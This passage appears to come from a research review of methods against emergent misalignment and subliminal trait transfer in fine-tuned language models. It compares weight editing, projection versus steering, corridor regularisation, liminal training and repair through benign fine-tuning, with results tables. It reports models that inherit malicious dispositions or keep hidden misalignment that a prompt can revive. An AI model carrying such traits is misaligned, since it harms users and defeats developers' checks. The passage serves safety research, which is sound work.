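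The dose test is a good idea, but a perfect repair would fail this version of it. The comparison model, the original Qwen, had never been misaligned, yet it also became misaligned at a dose of 0.15. An edit that exactly undid harmful fine-tuning would restore that model and so give the same result. The signal is also injected after the edited matrices have written their output, so an edit that only stops them from writing cannot block it. The test therefore shows that the model can still adopt the persona when something else supplies the signal.

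For an inherited trait, a more useful version would measure the dose that the affected student, the edited student and their base model each need to reach the same fixed level of the behaviour. The affected student should need a smaller dose than the base model, because its weights already supply part of the signal. An edit that removed the trait should raise the required dose to the base model's level. If the edited student still needed less, part of the trait would probably remain.

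Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt that invited bad behaviour, without any injection, and the margin rose. This rise is above the threshold in the paper's main text but below it in the appendix, so it is weak evidence that a trigger can revive the behaviour.

### How far the failed edits generalise

Nadaf worked alone on one 14-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it only with adapters. Only the second edit involved misaligned models, and it changed very little of their weights. Nadaf did not test any of the edits on freely written answers, and the margin can give a different result from such answers. In another of Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. After training, however, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with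 4.5% to 8.0% for the models trained on the teaching version.

All three edits also relied on the assumption that a direction found in activations is the right one to remove from the weights. Nadaf found a more promising target by looking at what fine-tuning had changed. The weight changes in the three published models were concentrated in eight output directions, which Nadaf calls the write core. In a new fine-tune, about 17% of the weight change was in these directions, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking changes in these directions during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model lost much of its ability to write in the voice of a harmful character. Nadaf did not try the obvious next experiment, which is to edit the write core after training.

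The results are therefore evidence against one way of choosing the edit, but not against weight editing in general. NEEDLE succeeded with directions taken from activations, but it edited 23 consecutive layers in models that already had the unwanted behaviour.

### Projection and steering can have opposite effects

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some independent support for prevention. Nadaf reports that they blocked a persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code, which reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%. With full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, blocking reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. These reductions are less complete than Nadaf's, but the model kept its coding skill after the low-rank training, which shows that prevention can leave the narrow skill intact.

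Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but this raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, across three training runs at each size. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. A projection sets the persona component to zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push it far below zero. They suggest that training then compensates by strengthening the persona, which would leave the model with too much of it once the steering stopped.

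### Keeping a known trait inside a corridor

Nadaf's training data contained openly bad advice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, addressed inherited traits directly, using teachers that wrote number sequences. Their method, corridor regularisation, measures how far a student has moved towards a named trait and penalises it for moving too far.

The measurement uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations. The researchers write a set of questions with several possible answers, some expressing the trait and some neutral. They record how probable the base model finds each answer under system prompts that induce the trait and under neutral ones, and derive a set of weights $w$ that captures the difference. During training, they calculate

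$$d = w\cdot(\ell-\ell_0),$$

where $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ contain the log-probabilities that the student and the base model give to the answers under the normal system prompt. The training loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\big[\max(0,\,d-\tau)^2+\max(0,\,-d-\tau)^2\big].$$

As long as $d$ stays between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, training proceeds as usual. Outside that range, the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

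The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait. The last column compares the two students' accuracy on the number task, in percentage points:

| Model and trait | Base model | Ordinary training | With the corridor | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, malicious responses | 0.0 | 29.55 | 6.45 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, owls | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.10 |
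| Qwen2.5-7B, tigers | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, owls | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.34 |

Prevention barely reduced Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's by about four points for each animal. Malicious responses fell by more than three quarters but did not disappear, and the results varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 5.3 points). The tiger rate fell below the base model's, so keeping $d$ near zero does not always keep behaviour at its original level.

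Liu and colleagues compared the corridor with a more general penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's. When the KL penalty reduced malicious responses at least as much as the corridor did, it also lowered task accuracy by about 12 points. This makes sense because the KL penalty discourages every change in the model's predictions, including those the task requires.

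They also tried a version that corrects each proposed weight update using the gradient of $d$ with respect to the weights. This kept the final measurement inside the corridor in all 30 runs and reduced the trait in all four combinations of model and trait where ordinary training had transferred it. Nadaf's projection of the weight updates had no effect, but it used a direction taken straight from the activations, whereas the gradient accounts for every route by which a weight can influence the measurement, including through later layers. Nadaf lists an edit based on such a gradient among the untried options, and the success of Liu and colleagues' version during training is a reason to try it on a model that has already been trained.

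A model may easily learn a trait in another way when training penalises only one measured direction. Nadaf cites two earlier attempts in which this happened. In one, the model represented the trait along other directions, and in the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might also leave their corridor with longer training.

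### Liminal training

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, use the more general KL penalty but vary its strength over time. Their method, liminal training, minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{base model}\,\Vert\,\text{student}).$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This is meant to hold the student close to the base model while it is most likely to acquire the trait, then let it learn the task more freely. *Liminal Training* (2025), an earlier version of the work, found that two small Qwen models acquired animal preferences suddenly, within the first 10 to 20 training steps. In the later experiments the pattern was less regular, and some preferences rose sharply and then reversed.

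The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the teacher's data were worked solutions to mathematics problems, ordinary training made students 3.3 percentage points more likely, on average, to name the teacher's animal. Liminal training reduced this increase to 0.9 points. Students gained 22.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under liminal training and 23.0 under ordinary training. Results varied between models. Llama 3 8B gained 7.3 points less on GSM8K under liminal training than under ordinary training, and Gemma 3 4B still became 4.1 points more likely to name the animal.

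Timing mattered in a further test with a teacher that always answered in French. The student received questions in English, and the researchers measured how often it replied in French during training:

| Training method | Replies in French | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| KL penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
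| KL penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant KL penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

A late penalty was worse on both measures than an early one. French was visible in the training data, so this experiment does not involve a hidden trait. But it suggests that part of the 12-point drop in Liu and colleagues' comparison might depend on when the KL penalty applies, not only on how strong it is.

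Liminal training requires an extra run of the base model at every step. If the model is trained with adapters, this run doesn't need a second copy of the weights, because switching the adapters off restores the base model. The main gap in the evidence concerns safety. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably make their models inherit misalignment, so they could not test the method against it.

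### Repair with a few benign examples

Further fine-tuning can repair a model that is already misaligned. In a study of persona features, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, and the remaining case was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

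The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject reverses more of the harmful training, while data from another subject mainly suppresses its spread. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also caution that other forms of misalignment may be harder to repair. Nadaf notes that the experiment used a single misaligned model and no repeated runs.

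Later studies that Nadaf reviews give more reason for caution. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies reduced misalignment but can leave some that appears only in particular contexts, including some that are harmless in themselves. A fair comparison with weight editing would use the same tests on repaired and edited models to see whether the misalignment can be revived. For emergent misalignment, weight editing would still have to improve on a repair that takes about a hundred examples and no knowledge of the model's internals.

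### What a developer has to know first

Nadaf's projection and corridor regularisation both need a named trait, because someone has to write the system prompts that bring it out. STIFLE might help name the trait if several students of the same teacher were available. Corridor regularisation can cover more than one trait. Liu and colleagues tried it with two, but they leave open how well it would work with a large or unknown set.

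Liminal training can be used without knowing what the trait is, but the base model must be free of it, because the penalty pulls the student towards the base model's behaviour. If the base model had already inherited the trait from an earlier generation, liminal training would help to preserve it.

Benign fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. The developer does not need a direction or a diagnosis of the cause, but the new data must conflict with the trait. Correct health advice conflicts with a disposition to harm users but not with a love of owls, so there is little reason to expect training on it to remove that preference.

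Prevention is also available only to whoever trains the student. Someone who receives a finished model has to edit it, fine-tune it further or filter its behaviour while it runs. A reliable weight edit would be most useful in this situation, but Nadaf's edits failed there.

These experiments do not show whether developers use weight editing to remove traits from models they release. OpenAI is a major developer, but in its study it repaired an experimental copy of GPT-4o by fine-tuning. It recommended checking that training data are correct, especially near the end of training.
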